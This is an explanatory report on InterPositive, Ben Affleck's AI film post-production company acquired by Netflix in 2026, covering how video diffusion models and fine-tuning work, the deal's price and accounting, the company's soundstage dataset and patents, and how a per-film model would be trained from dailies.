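# InterPositive's AI post-production tools and the guardrails meant to protect filmmakers' choices

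## Post-production, video models and the company Netflix bought

InterPositive makes AI tools that alter and repair film footage. The actor and director Ben Affleck founded the company in 2022, and Netflix bought it in March 2026. Its tools are mainly for post-production, the editing, visual effects, colour and sound work done after shooting. According to Netflix and the trade press, filmmakers can use them to correct lighting, replace backgrounds, fix continuity and supply shots that nobody filmed. Affleck also promises "restraints", meaning guardrails that keep creative decisions with the filmmakers. The company has published little about how any of this works, so this section starts with what post-production involves and what video models in general do.

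### From the set to the finished cut

To shoot a two-minute conversation between a brother and sister at a kitchen table, a crew might film the whole scene in a wide shot, then film it again over each person's shoulder and in a close-up of each face, moving the camera and lights each time. With four takes of each of these five set-ups, the crew would have about forty minutes of footage for two minutes of film.

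Dailies are the raw footage from each day's shooting. A scene's coverage is the set of angles and shot sizes filmed for it, which limits what the editor can do later. For example, the editor cannot cut to a close-up of the house keys on the table if nobody filmed one.

All that repetition causes another problem. Over an afternoon, the brother's coffee goes down, someone refills it, a sleeve gets pushed up, and the sun moves across the window. The scene lasts two unbroken minutes on screen, so a cup that is half empty in one shot and full in the next is a continuity error. A script supervisor watches for these errors on set and keeps notes, but some get through. The editor can also create new ones by joining the start of one take to the end of another.

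After the shoot, an assistant matches sound to picture and sorts the dailies. The editor picks takes, builds a rough version of the scene and refines it with the director until they "lock" the picture, meaning they stop changing which frames appear and in what order. Gaps in the footage usually show up during editing. If the scene turns out to need those keys, the production can pay for a crew and a kitchen again to film them, or enlarge a corner of the wide shot and lose sharpness. The editor can also cut the scene another way.

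Visual effects artists change what is in the image. In the kitchen scene, they might replace the view through the window or paint out a microphone that dipped into frame. To put a new view behind the brother, an artist must separate him from the old one, often by tracing his outline frame by frame (rotoscoping), and then layer him over the new one (compositing). Film normally runs at 24 frames a second, so a four-second shot takes 96 outlines.

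Near the end of post-production, a colourist grades the film, adjusting brightness, contrast and colour so that shots filmed hours apart look like the same moment, and giving the whole film its look. Grading can darken or warm one side of the brother's face, but it cannot easily move a shadow cast during filming. Changing the apparent light in a shot afterwards is called relighting, and it is harder because it requires an estimate of the shape of the face and the room.

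### How a video model makes pictures

Most current video generators are diffusion models or closely related models. Netflix did not say in its announcement which kind InterPositive uses, so the explanation below covers the general technique.

Training begins with real clips. A program mixes each clip with random noise, the video equivalent of static, in a proportion that varies from one example to the next:

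noisy clip = a × clip + b × noise

The picture is almost clean when a is near 1 and b is near 0, and almost entirely static when the values are reversed. A neural network takes the noisy clip, the noise level and usually a caption, and estimates the noise. The training program compares that estimate with the noise it added and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. It repeats this a huge number of times. The network can only get good at the task if its weights come to reflect regularities in the footage, such as faces keeping their shape from frame to frame and shadows moving with whatever casts them.

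To generate a clip, the program starts from pure static. It uses the network to estimate the noise, removes a little of it, and repeats, often a few dozen times, until a clean clip is left. The network typically processes many frames together, which helps keep motion consistent from one frame to the next. Different starting static gives a different clip.

Raw video contains too much data for this to be practical. Four seconds of high-definition footage has roughly 600 million colour values. Developers therefore train a separate encoder to compress the clip, run the noise procedure on the compressed version, and use a decoder to expand the result into full frames. A common setup reduces the number of values by a factor of about fifty. Encoding and decoding lose some fine detail, even in parts of the picture that no one meant to change.

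Left alone, the procedure produces some plausible clip or other. Guidance narrows it down:

- Text is the loosest form. A language network turns the prompt into numbers that steer every noise estimate. Many systems compute the estimate twice, with the prompt and without it, and then exaggerate the difference so that the prompt has more pull.
- Images say more. A still can fix the first frame, or serve as a reference for a face or a room.
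- Existing footage says most of all, because it can fix position, movement and timing in every frame.

Text guidance also depends on words meaning the same thing to the artist as they do in the training captions. MovieLabs, a research venture of the big Hollywood studios, has a shared glossary for this purpose, the *Creative Vocabulary*, which is meant to let artists keep using established film language when they control generative models.

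The procedure doesn't check the output against what was actually in the kitchen. If the director asks a model for the missing close-up of the keys, the model can follow another shot that shows them clearly. Without such a shot, it bases their shape on patterns in the training footage, so the keys look plausible but may not match the ones the prop master put on the table.

A model learns those patterns in stages. In base training, the long first stage, developers train a network on a large and varied body of footage. The resulting base model can produce generic kitchens, faces and rain. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, specialised set of data, such as a few hours of one film, so that the model produces the kitchen and the actress's face from that film.

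Fine-tuning takes much less computation than the original training because the model has already learned most of the general skills. One popular method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional tables of numbers alongside them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a typical add-on holds about 131,000 numbers, less than one per cent of the nearly 17 million in the original. But a model that makes too many passes over too little footage starts to reproduce the examples and gets worse at anything they don't contain.

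InterPositive uses different footage at each of the two stages. The company filmed its own soundstage dataset to train its models, and each production supplies its own dailies. Press accounts sometimes confuse the two.

### Editing filmed footage and generating a clip

A video model given only a text prompt generates the whole shot, including the actors, the room, the lighting and the look of the lens. An editing tool starts from an existing shot and is meant to change only part of it.

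The simplest way is to use a mask. An artist marks the window, and the program regenerates that area, guided by the surrounding picture. Because encoding loses some detail, a careful compositor then lays the new window over the original camera frames, keeping every other pixel as filmed.

Another way is to add only some noise to the filmed shot, then remove it under new guidance. A little noise preserves the actors' positions and most of the detail but permits only small changes. More noise allows bigger changes but loses more of the original.

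Relighting fits neither method well, since light affects everything in the frame. A relighting model generally takes the whole shot as guidance and generates every frame again, including the actor's face. "Editing" can therefore alter footage to quite different degrees. Replacing a window can leave the performance untouched, while relighting may run the performance through the model, and a missing shot may have no filmed frames of its own to preserve.

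InterPositive's tools are "not text to video prompts," Elizabeth Stone, Netflix's chief product and technology officer, said in TheWrap's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck’s AI Production Startup*. In a video Netflix released with the deal, quoted in The Next Web's *Netflix buys Ben Affleck’s AI filmmaking startup* (2026), Affleck also said the tools are not about "generating something from nothing". Bloomberg Law's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck-Founded AI Moviemaking Business* (2026) describes a tool for adjusting colours, applying effects and reframing shots in an existing film.

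All of that concerns what goes into the tools, and doesn't show that the technology inside them is of a different kind. The Ankler's *Why Did Ben Affleck Start an AI Company in Secret?* separates generative models such as OpenAI's Sora, which create new video, from production tools that clean up effects or adjust lighting, and from digital doubles of actors. These categories fit the disputes in Hollywood, where the loudest anger is at models like Sora, but they fit the technology less well because a production tool can have a generative model inside it. Netflix itself uses the generative label in its *Q1 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026), which gives the reason for buying InterPositive as providing creators with "a broader set of GenAI tools".

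### The company and the sale

Affleck's account of the founding comes from company material and interviews around the sale. In Netflix's announcement of the deal, *Innovation for Filmmaking, By Filmmakers*, he writes that he spent much of 2022 watching AI enter production and found that the models didn't meet filmmakers' needs. In the video, TheWrap reports, he says early demonstrations of generative video "really scared" him until he noticed how often the results failed. He also worried that engineers would develop the technology without filmmakers.

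Affleck then kept quiet about his company for four years. It did business as Fin Bone LLC, in what Stephen Follows, who writes data studies of the film industry, calls "stealth mode". Affleck still talked about AI in public. At a CNBC conference in 2024, he said that AI "cannot write you Shakespeare" and described it as a craftsman. The Next Web points out that he didn't mention he owned an AI business.

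The UK Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/004* (2026), dated 23 January, linked Fin Bone, LLC to the name InterPositive before Netflix did. It lists the company's application for the word INTERPOSITIVE, an old laboratory term for a positive print made from the camera negative as a step towards release copies. Fin Bone filed the application on 8 January, claiming priority from an American application of 1 October 2025. The application covers downloadable software, software by subscription, and programming interfaces for putting "video models and outputs" into other companies' film and advertising pipelines. This suggests the company was keeping open the option of selling to anyone, but the evidence is weak because applicants often claim more than they intend to use. That option seems to have closed with the sale. The Next Web reports that Netflix told the press it would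 offer the technology to its creative partners and had no plans to sell it commercially.

The American trademark date fits the rest of the chronology. TheWrap reports that Affleck's team began showing the model to outsiders a few months before the end of 2025. The Next Web, citing the trade paper Deadline, says Affleck began talks with Netflix that autumn. Spencer Neumann, Netflix's chief financial officer, said on the *FQ1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that the company's January forecast had included $275 million of acquisition-related costs, part of which was for the then-unannounced InterPositive purchase. He did not say how much.

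Netflix announced the purchase on 5 March 2026. The whole team moved to Netflix, and Affleck became a senior adviser. Press reports differ slightly on the team's size. Bloomberg Law reported "about a dozen" people on the day of the announcement, while TheWrap reported "around 16 engineers, researchers, creatives and producers". Sixteen is the better figure because Netflix confirmed it, according to The Next Web.

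Netflix did not disclose a price. Six days later, Bloomberg Law's *Netflix to Pay as Much as $600 Million* (2026) reported a figure of up to $600 million, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said the cash paid was less, and that InterPositive's owners would earn more if the business met certain performance targets.

Netflix's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report it filed with the US securities regulator for the three months to 31 March, gives a firmer figure. It records an acquisition in March "for a total purchase price of approximately $587 million", all in cash. The note on the acquisition doesn't name the company, but it is fairly safe to identify it as InterPositive. It is the only completed acquisition the note lists, the month matches, the price is just below Bloomberg's upper figure, and Netflix told shareholders that it acquired InterPositive in that quarter.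 The Express Tribune's *Ben Affleck's AI venture lands $587m Netflix payday after surprise acquisition* (2026) made the same connection in July, and presented the figure as news although it was already in the first-quarter report.

The $587 million is nearly $37 million for each of the 16 staff, and about 60 per cent of what Netflix spent on technology and development in the quarter.

It is less clear how Netflix accounted for the performance payments, because the filing doesn't mention them. Under American accounting rules, a buyer generally has to include the estimated value of such payments in the purchase price if they are part of what it pays for the company. If they depend on people staying in their jobs, the buyer treats them as wages for later work. That would explain why the filing shows only cash, but neither Netflix nor Bloomberg's sources have said that the payments depended on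 people staying.

The first-quarter filing doesn't break down the price either. Netflix accounted for the purchase as a business combination, which requires a buyer to value each thing it can identify, such as software or patents, and record the remainder as goodwill. Those figures would have given outsiders a rough idea of how much Netflix thought the existing technology was worth, compared with the team and what it might build next. The balance sheet has no separate line for goodwill or acquired technology, so both would fall under "other non-current assets". That line grew by about $627 million over the quarter, but it also includes office leases and other items, so the split can't be worked out from it. Accounting rules give a buyer up to a year to settle these values, and a later filing could still include them.

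## The soundstage dataset and what it teaches about camera and light

Affleck describes the soundstage dataset in only a few sentences of the deal announcement. The company's patents describe in far more detail how to turn film footage into training data, but they may cover methods the company never used.

### Why Affleck wanted new footage

In Netflix's announcement, Affleck gives lens distortion and light that changes across a scene as two physical examples of what the AI models of 2022 couldn't handle. Both are common on set. A wide lens can bend a straight door frame outwards near the edge of the picture, so a replacement door with straight sides looks wrong beside it. When an actor walks from the window to the stove, he passes from daylight into lamplight, and the shadows on his face change.

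He also complained about control. He wanted a vocabulary "that matched the language cinematographers and directors already spoke", along with the consistency they would expect. At the CNBC conference in 2024, he had also pointed to problems with control and quality in AI tools and described language models as "just cross-pollinating things that exist" (Fortune, 2024).

The video generators of 2022 made clips a few seconds long with obvious faults. Later models are much better, so the complaint about quality is out of date, but the one about vocabulary has held up well, and researchers with no stake in InterPositive share it. CHAI, a captioning project at Carnegie Mellon University, worked with more than 100 professional filmmakers and defined about 200 terms for things like shot size, focus and camera movement. According to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, the project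 found that models fail at cinematic prompts because their training captions lack precise filmmaking terms, not because the models lack capacity. A fairly small model further trained on CHAI's captions matched one of OpenAI's GPT-5 models.

The usual way to caption millions of clips is with another AI model. *VIVECaption*, a technical report from Adobe (Ananth, Liu and Cai, 2026), calls caption quality a critical bottleneck in training image and video generators. It finds that automatic captioners invent details and miss fine ones, and that the mismatched captions make the generator worse. If a captioner writes "the camera moves closer" for two quite different techniques, the generator can't learn to tell them apart by name.

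### What the company filmed

Affleck writes that he and a small team filmed on "a controlled soundstage with all the familiarities of a full production". A soundstage is a large soundproofed building where a crew can put up sets and control every light. Because the light doesn't change with the sun, the crew can film a kitchen set with one lens, then film it again with another and keep everything else the same. Four lenses, three camera heights and five lighting set-ups would give 60 versions of one moment. If two versions differ only in the position of a lamp, any difference between the pictures must come from moving the lamp.

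It isn't clear from the announcement whether the team filmed in this systematic way, but Affleck had at least thought about doing so. Beverly Boy's *10 Things to Know About Ben Affleck's AI Patent Filings*, a list on a production company's blog, includes an application about training models "with parameter variation in filmmaking".

It is unusual to shoot AI training footage like a real production. Companies that commission it often want clean, evenly lit pictures. Poghosyan (2026), in *Cinematic vs. AI Training Footage*, a guide on a data seller's blog, warns experienced videographers that a client may reject a beautiful shot because the lighting is too moody. Evenly lit pictures make sense for teaching a model to recognise objects, but a model for repairing drama footage needs examples of half-dark faces and blurred backgrounds because it will have to work on shots like these.

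Affleck describes the results as "deliberately smaller datasets and models focused on filmmaking techniques — rather than performances". However, the trade paper Deadline, as quoted by the newsletter FutureParty, describes the dataset as visual data "created by human actors on a secure soundstage". The distinction seems to concern what the company wanted the models to learn. For example, it might label a clip with the lens and the lamp positions but not with how the actor delivered a line. But a video model trains on all the pixels in a clip, including the actor's face and movements, so it will learn something about people whatever the labels cover. The Next Web (2026) reports that InterPositive's technology doesn't create synthetic actors or fabricate performances. This describes what the tools are for, but the choice of training footage can't guarantee that they won't do these things.

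"Smaller" is also hard to pin down, since the announcement gives no hours of footage or number of shots.

Accounts differ on how long the filming took. One figure, eight months, seems to come from a clip of Affleck speaking, probably at the Bloomberg Screentime conference in Los Angeles on 30 September 2026. *Ben Affleck Walks Back Matt Damon's 'Claim' Netflix Demanded Plot Repetition* (Cheng, 2026), published by TheWrap, confirms that he appeared there but not that he gave the figure. In another post, Beverly Boy says the filming took "years" but gives no source. Netflix's announcement has neither figure. Both would fit into the four years between the company's founding and its sale, and both could be true if it filmed in several blocks. Eight months is the better guess because it probably comes from Affleck, but it is unconfirmed.

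Eight months of filming would still produce a relatively small dataset. If the team filmed five days a week for 35 weeks and recorded three hours a day, a generous estimate, it would have about 525 hours of footage. Developers train general video models on far more, so the soundstage dataset more likely served to fine-tune a base model than to train one from scratch.

### What the patents can and can't show

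American law lets an inventor patent a method without making a working version, as long as the patent explains the method well enough for a skilled person to carry it out. Inventors also tend to claim more than they plan to use, to keep competitors out. The filings below are therefore good evidence of what Affleck and his team were thinking about, but weak evidence of what is inside the tools Netflix now owns.

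Press accounts differ on how many patents there are and which one matters most. Beverly Boy counts 14 filings, made up of three granted US patents and 11 international applications. An international application is only a request that national offices then examine, and some of the 11 cover the same inventions as American filings. The count also leaves out US 12,322,036, the Lidar patent, which an American patent examiner has cited as granted, so there are at least four US patents. Marshall Gerstein's *Patent Strategy Behind a Breakout AI Company*, a notice from InterPositive's patent lawyers, mentions an "accelerated, strategic international patent portfolio" but gives no number.

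Moneywise treats a patent on video language models as the one underlying the company, while Follows treats the captioner patent as the one. Beverly Boy attributes the captioner's list of camera features to the video language patent, but Follows read the captioner patent in full and is the better guide to its contents.

The patent dates help explain how the company stayed hidden, because anyone searching for Affleck's patents in late 2024 would have found very little. The synthetic-data application goes back to a provisional filing of 7 June 2024. Patent offices normally publish an international application 18 months after the earliest filing date, so this one was due in December 2025, and all 11 international applications appeared that month. The three American patents on Beverly Boy's list carry the code B1, which means the US office did not publish them before granting them.

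### A model that labels shots

US 12,511,904, granted in December 2025, covers a way of training a captioner, a model that describes footage. InterPositive's captioner is meant to describe how a scene was filmed, whereas ordinary captioners describe what is in the picture, such as a man at a table. *What does the patent behind Netflix's acquisition of Ben Affleck's AI company* (Follows, 2026) lists six features that the model learns to recognise. The table applies them to the kitchen scene.

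| Feature | A label for the kitchen scene | Is one frame enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Focal length (how strongly the lens magnifies) | 35 mm lens, with much of the room in view | Roughly, from the perspective |
| Camera movement | The camera slides half a metre to the right | No |
| Depth of field (how much is in focus) | The brother is sharp and the window is blurred | Yes |
| Camera angle | From table height, looking up | Yes |
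| Occlusion (one thing hiding part of another) | The cup hides the sister's fingers | Yes |
| Parallax | The brother crosses the frame faster than the wall behind him | No |

Follows explains that training starts with a large collection of clips, each with a description or other data about the shot. Software pulls frames from each clip and converts them into numbers that a network can process. Each frame gets labels for the features in it. The captioner then trains much as a video model does, except that it predicts these labels instead of noise. Two of the six features exist only across time, so the captioner has to compare frames to label them correctly.

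Footage shot on a soundstage is easy to label accurately because the camera crew knows which lens they used. For a clip from an old film, a person would have to guess the focal length by eye, and two people might guess differently. MovieLabs presents its filmmaking glossary partly as a guide for relabelling data in which people have used terms inconsistently.

Once the captioner works, developers can run it over unlabelled footage and use its captions to train a video generator. A director could then ask for "a slow push-in on a 50 mm lens" with some hope that the generator had learned those words from the right kind of shot. But if the captioner confuses 35 mm and 50 mm lenses, the generator will learn the same mistake. Follows thinks few filmmakers would object to a model that gives them useful information about their footage, "assuming the information is correct". The most important figure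 here is the captioner's accuracy, which InterPositive has not published.

The "large collection" in the patent also seems inconsistent with the "deliberately smaller datasets" in the announcement, and the public record doesn't explain the difference. Affleck may have meant small compared with the footage used to train a general video model, or the patent may describe a captioner trained on more than the soundstage dataset.

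### Measuring the set with Lidar

US patent 12,322,036 covers the use of Lidar. A Lidar scanner sends out a laser pulse and calculates distance from the time the light takes to return, which is about 67 nanoseconds for a wall 10 metres away. Many thousands of pulses in different directions produce a cloud of points that traces the shape of the room.

An examiner at the US patent office copied out the patent's first claim while comparing it with a later application from the company. That comparison is available in Prosecution Insights' *Training AI Models with Synthetic and Real-World Filmmaking Data*, a page that tracks the later application. The claimed method has four steps:

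1. Match flat video to three-dimensional Lidar data.
2. Take in detailed records of camera settings, shot composition and lighting set-ups.
3. Process those records together with the Lidar data.
4. Train AI models on the result, so that they can simulate professional filmmaking techniques.

According to the claim, the purpose is to improve the "realism and quality of generated video content". So this patent covers training models that generate video, even though Affleck presents the company's products as tools for working on existing footage.

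The first step is to give each pixel a distance. Software needs to know where the scanner stood in relation to the camera and how the lens bends the picture, so it can work out where each scanned point would land in the frame. A scan made before the take will cover the walls and the table, but not the brother, who walks in later. To get his distance, the crew would have to scan while the camera runs or estimate it afterwards, and the claim is broad enough to cover either method.

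Effects crews already use lidar scans to build digital copies of sets, and the visual effects magazine VFX Voice lists film production among the industries that have adopted lidar. According to the patent, the new part is using the scans to train a model. Beverly Boy adds that the filings describe simulating dolly, crane and handheld shots from the distance data, and adjusting the lighting after the shoot.

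In the announcement, Affleck mentions matching the vocabulary of cinematographers, which is what the captioner does, but he doesn't mention Lidar. The captioner is therefore somewhat more likely to be in use than the Lidar method.

### What half a metre of camera movement reveals

Parallax shows why someone would want both labels and distances. When a camera slides sideways, near things cross the frame faster than far things. For a camera that moves sideways without turning, the amount follows from simple geometry. A point that is a distance Z in front of the lens and X to one side of it lands on the sensor at focal length × X ÷ Z from the centre. Sliding the camera changes X by the same amount for every point and leaves Z alone. Therefore:

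shift = focal length × camera movement ÷ distance

Suppose the lens is 35 mm and the camera moves 0.5 metres. The brother sits 2 metres away, and the far wall of the set is 10 metres away.

- Brother: 35 mm × 0.5 m ÷ 2 m = 8.75 mm
- Wall: 35 mm × 0.5 m ÷ 10 m = 1.75 mm

Many cinema cameras have a sensor about 25 mm wide. On a sensor that size, the brother moves across 35 per cent of the frame. The wall is five times as far away, so it moves across 7 per cent, a fifth as much.

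An error in these numbers is easy to see on screen. If a tool replaces the wall and slides the new one by 3 mm instead of 1.75 mm, the wall will look closer than 6 metres and the room will look smaller.

With only the pictures, and no labels or Lidar, a program can still measure the two shifts. From their ratio it can calculate that the wall is five times as far away as the brother, but it can't calculate either distance. A camera that moved a metre, past an actor 4 metres away and a wall 20 metres away, would produce the same shifts. If everything on the set were also twice as big, it would produce the same pictures. This is why a well-made miniature can pass for a real building. A model can often guess the scale because it has processed many faces and cups of ordinary size.

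With the lens label and the Lidar distances, only the camera movement is left to find:

- From the brother: 8.75 mm × 2 m ÷ 35 mm = 0.5 m
- From the wall: 1.75 mm × 10 m ÷ 35 mm = 0.5 m

The two answers match, as they should, and every other point on the set gives another check. If a point gives a different answer, either its distance is wrong or the object there moved.

Labels also help separate techniques that look alike. Zooming from 35 mm to 70 mm doubles the size of everything in the frame. Moving the camera from 2 metres to 1 metre away from the brother also doubles his size, but the wall, now 9 metres away instead of 10, grows by only 11 per cent. A careless caption would describe both shots as moving closer. Accurate labels give a model a chance to learn that zooming enlarges the whole picture evenly, while moving the camera changes the brother's size relative to the room.

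Large general video models already produce convincing parallax, and most learned it from huge numbers of moving shots without distance measurements, so a video model may not need Lidar. But labels and distances should let a developer get the same result with much less footage, and let a filmmaker ask for a specific lens and camera move. Those benefits fit InterPositive's aim of using small datasets and a cinematographer's vocabulary. The argument still rests on geometry, because InterPositive hasn't released a test comparing models trained with and without Lidar.

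### Why light needs labels too

Lighting has a similar ambiguity. The brightness of a wall on screen depends on how much light reaches it and how much of that light the paint reflects. Pale paint that reflects 40 per cent of the light under a dim lamp can look the same as darker paint that reflects 20 per cent under a lamp twice as strong. It is often impossible to tell which it is from one frame. If the director asks for a brighter lamp, a relighting tool has to determine how much of the wall's darkness comes from the paint.

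On a controlled stage, the crew can film the wall, move the lamp and film it again. The paint hasn't changed, so the lamp accounts for the whole difference. Knowing the distances also helps, because light from a small bare lamp weakens with the square of the distance. A cheek 1 metre from the lamp gets four times as much light as a shoulder 2 metres from it, if both face the lamp. Given the lamp's position and the shape of the room, a program can estimate where the shadows should fall and compare that with the footage.

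Moving lamps by hand is slow, but a program can move them thousands of times in a computer-generated scene, where the exact position and strength of every lamp are known. *Light Craft*, a film-lighting research project from MIT Design Intelligence, uses this kind of synthetic data to train models meant to assist crews on set. Affleck's company tried to patent a broader version of the idea.

### The synthetic-data application

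Application 18/959,354, filed on 25 November 2024, describes combining computer-made examples with real footage. Like the Lidar patent, it starts with camera, composition and lighting records and a Lidar scan. A computer uses these to generate synthetic data that imitates professional filmmaking. After scanning the kitchen, for instance, the company could render it with a different lens and an added lamp.

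Synthetic pictures have perfect labels but tend to look too clean. They can lack the grain, flare and small focus errors of real footage, so a model trained only on them may do badly on real footage. The application therefore mixes them with filmed material, including "raw daily footage annotated with second metadata", which would be labeled dailies separate from the synthetic data. The wording doesn't specify whose dailies they are, so they could come from a customer's production as well as InterPositive's own shoot.

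The other main element is feedback "generated during actual film production operations", which the system uses to update the model's weights. If colourists kept correcting the model's shadows for being too blue, for example, the company could use those corrections in further training.

One of the narrower claims covers "systematically altering key filmmaking variables" so that a model learns how each one affects the picture, as in the lamp experiment but with data. Another covers checking the generated video against set technical and creative standards. A third covers an interface where users specify what they want in the metadata's terms, such as a lens or a lighting set-up.

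The US patent office has not accepted any of this so far. The examiner first rejected the application on 9 September 2025. The company's representatives spoke to him by phone on 2 December and sent in amended claims six days later. The amended claims no longer give better video generation as the aim of the training, and they add the annotated daily footage. On 26 January 2026 the examiner issued a final rejection of all the remaining claims, on two grounds.

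One of the examiner's objections was obviousness. An inventor can't patent something that a skilled person would have found obvious from what already existed, even if no single earlier source contains all of it. The examiner relied mainly on two sources. Gonsalves's patent application, published in 2021, describes editing software that learns from the work of expert editors. A text on visual effects by El Fahli and a co-author describes how a crew member on set records lenses, camera angles and lights, and how crews scan sets with Lidar. The examiner reasoned that combining the two leads to the company's method. He cited a third source, on AI in the film industry, against the claims about quality checks and the user interface.

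The company objected that neither main source contained the whole method and that nobody had a good reason to combine them. The examiner replied that the company couldn't overcome the rejection by criticizing each source separately, because the rejection was based on the two combined.

His case is strongest on the records and the scans, because effects crews already collected that information. It is weaker on the other elements. He counted a digital model of a set as synthetic data, although the crews in that text build such models for effects shots and don't train AI on them. He also counted the raw material that expert editors work from as feedback from production, which is a strained reading. Examiners have to read claims as broadly as is reasonable, so the company may be able to overcome both objections by narrowing its claims.

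The other ground was double patenting. The examiner found the claims too close to those of the company's own Lidar patent when considered alongside the same outside sources. Owners can often solve this problem by filing a terminal disclaimer, which makes the second patent expire with the first.

A "final" rejection doesn't end an application. On 23 April 2026, after Netflix had bought the company, the applicant requested continued examination, which reopened the case. It was still pending on 29 May, the date of the latest available record. Prosecution Insights gives the application a 78 per cent chance of success, but that is only this examiner's grant rate (366 of 471 resolved cases) and doesn't factor in the two rejections.

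## How a production gets its own model from its dailies

The soundstage dataset can teach a model about lenses and lamps, but the model has to learn what the brother and sister's kitchen looks like from the production's own dailies. According to TheWrap, filmmakers feed their dailies into InterPositive's model and get back a "mini-model", or production model, for that film or show. Michigan Public's *Netflix acquires Ben Affleck's AI company* (2026) gives the same account, based on the video Netflix released with the deal. All the reports trace back to the company, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, but nothing published contradicts them.

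### From the shoot to the cut

The press accounts describe how a production supplies dailies, how the dailies become a model, and what the model is for. They include little about the later steps, so the description of them below follows normal effects practice.

1. The crew films the kitchen scene as it would anyway. Notes on lenses and lamp positions become more useful than usual, because they can serve as labels in training.
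2. The production supplies the dailies. Cinema cameras usually record a flat, low-contrast picture that leaves room for the colourist, whereas most online video already has its final look. Someone therefore has to convert the footage into a form the model can handle, cut it into clips of a few seconds and caption them.
3. A training program fine-tunes the base model on those clips and saves the result as the production model. Pulliam-Moore (2026), in *Bespoke AI models are the next big thing in filmmaking*, describes Netflix doing this with dailies from shoots still in progress. A model trained in the second week would know nothing of a set the crew first used in the sixth, so the production would need to train it again as footage came in.
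4. During editing, the director finds that the scene needs a close-up of the house keys. The request could combine a written description, a frame from the wide shot and a rough sketch of the framing.
5. The model returns several versions, and the director, editor and effects supervisor compare them with the shots on either side. If they like everything except the key ring, asking for another version may change the table too.
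6. The editor places the approved shot in the cut. If the picture is already locked, the shot must have exactly as many frames as the gap. It also has to go back into the camera's flat colour format so that the colourist can grade it with the rest of the scene.

This process was still partly a plan in March 2026, when Elizabeth Stone of Netflix told TheWrap that the tool was not "fully complete and ready to go" for every production. Netflix was moving the InterPositive team into Eyeline, its in-house effects and research arm, so specialists there may train the model and generate the shots, while the editor sees only the results.

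The move from soundstage to dailies also weakens Affleck's assurance that the models focus on techniques and not performances. According to TheWrap, he said in the video that the tool is "trained on the character that the actor has already built". He meant to reassure people that the tool wouldn't impose anything foreign on a performance. Training on the character makes technical sense, because a model can't keep the brother looking like himself in a relit shot without learning his face and how it moves. But it also means that a production's model learns from performances, even if the soundstage models didn't.

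### What the video language patent adds

US patent 12,438,995 is titled "Integration of video language models with AI for filmmaking". Moneywise's *Ben Affleck says the AI company he just sold to Netflix* reports that Affleck filed the application in November 2024 and that it describes a system trained on a production's own dailies. The idea of a model for each film therefore predates the sale to Netflix by more than a year.

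A video language model takes in video and text and produces text. An assistant editor could give it the kitchen dailies and ask which takes show the cup full. A video generator produces pictures, so the two can do different parts of the same job. The language model could search forty minutes of footage for every shot of the keys, then pass the clearest one to the generator as a reference. It could also caption the dailies before training, as the captioner in InterPositive's other patent would, or turn a request such as "match this to the wide shot" into settings for the generator.

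Any of these would fit the patent's title, but the company hasn't disclosed which of them its tools use. The filing gives more detail about the business Affleck had in mind. Moneywise quotes a passage on "AI service providers" whose fee is "a fraction of the cost savings", which implies an outside firm serving many productions. Since the sale, Netflix has been both the provider and the studio on its own productions.

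### Training one block out of forty

The network in a large video generator is usually a stack of blocks with the same design. Each block takes the numbers from the one below, adjusts them and passes them up. Fine-tuning can change the weights in every block or only in some, and developers call the unchanged blocks frozen.

Take a model with 14 billion weights in 40 equal blocks, which is about the size of the larger version of Wan 2.1, an open video model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If a developer freezes 39 blocks and trains the last one, the share of the model that changes is small:

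- 14 billion ÷ 40 = 350 million weights
- 350 million ÷ 14 billion = 2.5 per cent

Training only the last of the model's 40 blocks, or 2.5 per cent of them, still takes about 35 per cent of the computation needed to train the whole model. Every training clip has to pass through all 40 blocks before the program can compare the model's noise estimate with the real noise. Working out the corrections normally takes about twice as much computation as making the estimate. If the estimate takes 1 unit, training the whole model takes about 3 units per clip, and training the last block takes 1 + 2/40, or 1.05.

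Memory use falls much further because common training methods need about 16 bytes for each weight they change and 2 bytes for each frozen one. The table leaves out the memory for the clips.

| | Train all 40 blocks | Train the last block |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that change | 14 billion | 350 million |
| Work per clip | 3 units | 1.05 units |
| Memory for the weights | 224 GB | about 33 GB |
| New weights to store for each film | 28 GB | 0.7 GB |

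The 33 GB job could fit on one high-end graphics processor, and a studio could store one copy of the base model plus a 0.7 GB file for each film.

The 350 million weights trained on the kitchen footage are in the last block, which works on numbers the other 39 blocks have already computed, just before they become a noise estimate. The last block is better suited to learning surface qualities, such as the film's palette, the softness of an old lens or the texture of the wallpaper, than the brother's limp, because the frozen blocks have already determined most of the movement. The division isn't clean, though, because the generator runs the whole network dozens of times to make a clip, and whatever the last block changes in one run goes back through all 40 blocks in the next.

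To teach a model movement, developers would more likely add small tables of trainable weights throughout its layers. These tables can contain fewer new weights than one full block and still have a larger effect, so the percentage of weights changed is a poor guide to how different the model has become.

Everything else comes from the base model, including how a hand closes around a cup, how a sleeve folds, and how the back of a head looks when someone turns away.

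InterPositive hasn't said which weights it trains, so the one-block case is only an illustration.

### Why one film is not enough footage

A model overfits when it makes too many passes over too little footage. Suppose the brother wears a blue jumper in all forty minutes of the kitchen dailies. An overfitted model may treat the jumper as part of him, so if the director asks for him in a grey coat, the coat may come out blue and knitted.

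To check for overfitting, developers usually keep some footage out of training. They measure the model's error on both the training clips and the held-back clips, and stop training when the error on the held-back clips begins to rise while the error on the training clips is still falling.

This check is easy to get wrong because dailies are so repetitive. If the developer trains on take 2 and tests on take 3, a model that has simply memorised take 2 will score very well. It would be better to hold back a whole set-up, such as the sister's close-up, and test the model on it after training on the other angles. This is also much closer to the real task of supplying a shot that nobody filmed.

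The production wants the model to memorise some details, such as the exact wallpaper in a room. But memorising is not enough when the camera has to go somewhere it never went during the shoot, because the model then also needs general knowledge about rooms.

One film doesn't produce enough footage to provide that general knowledge. A crew that records three hours a day for 50 days ends up with 150 hours. For Stable Video Diffusion, an open model from 2023, the British company Stability AI reported collecting about 212 years of clips and keeping roughly 50 years after filtering out the poor ones. Fifty years is around 440,000 hours, nearly 3,000 times the film's footage. The soundstage dataset, generously estimated at 525 hours, is less than an 800th the size of Stability AI's filtered set.

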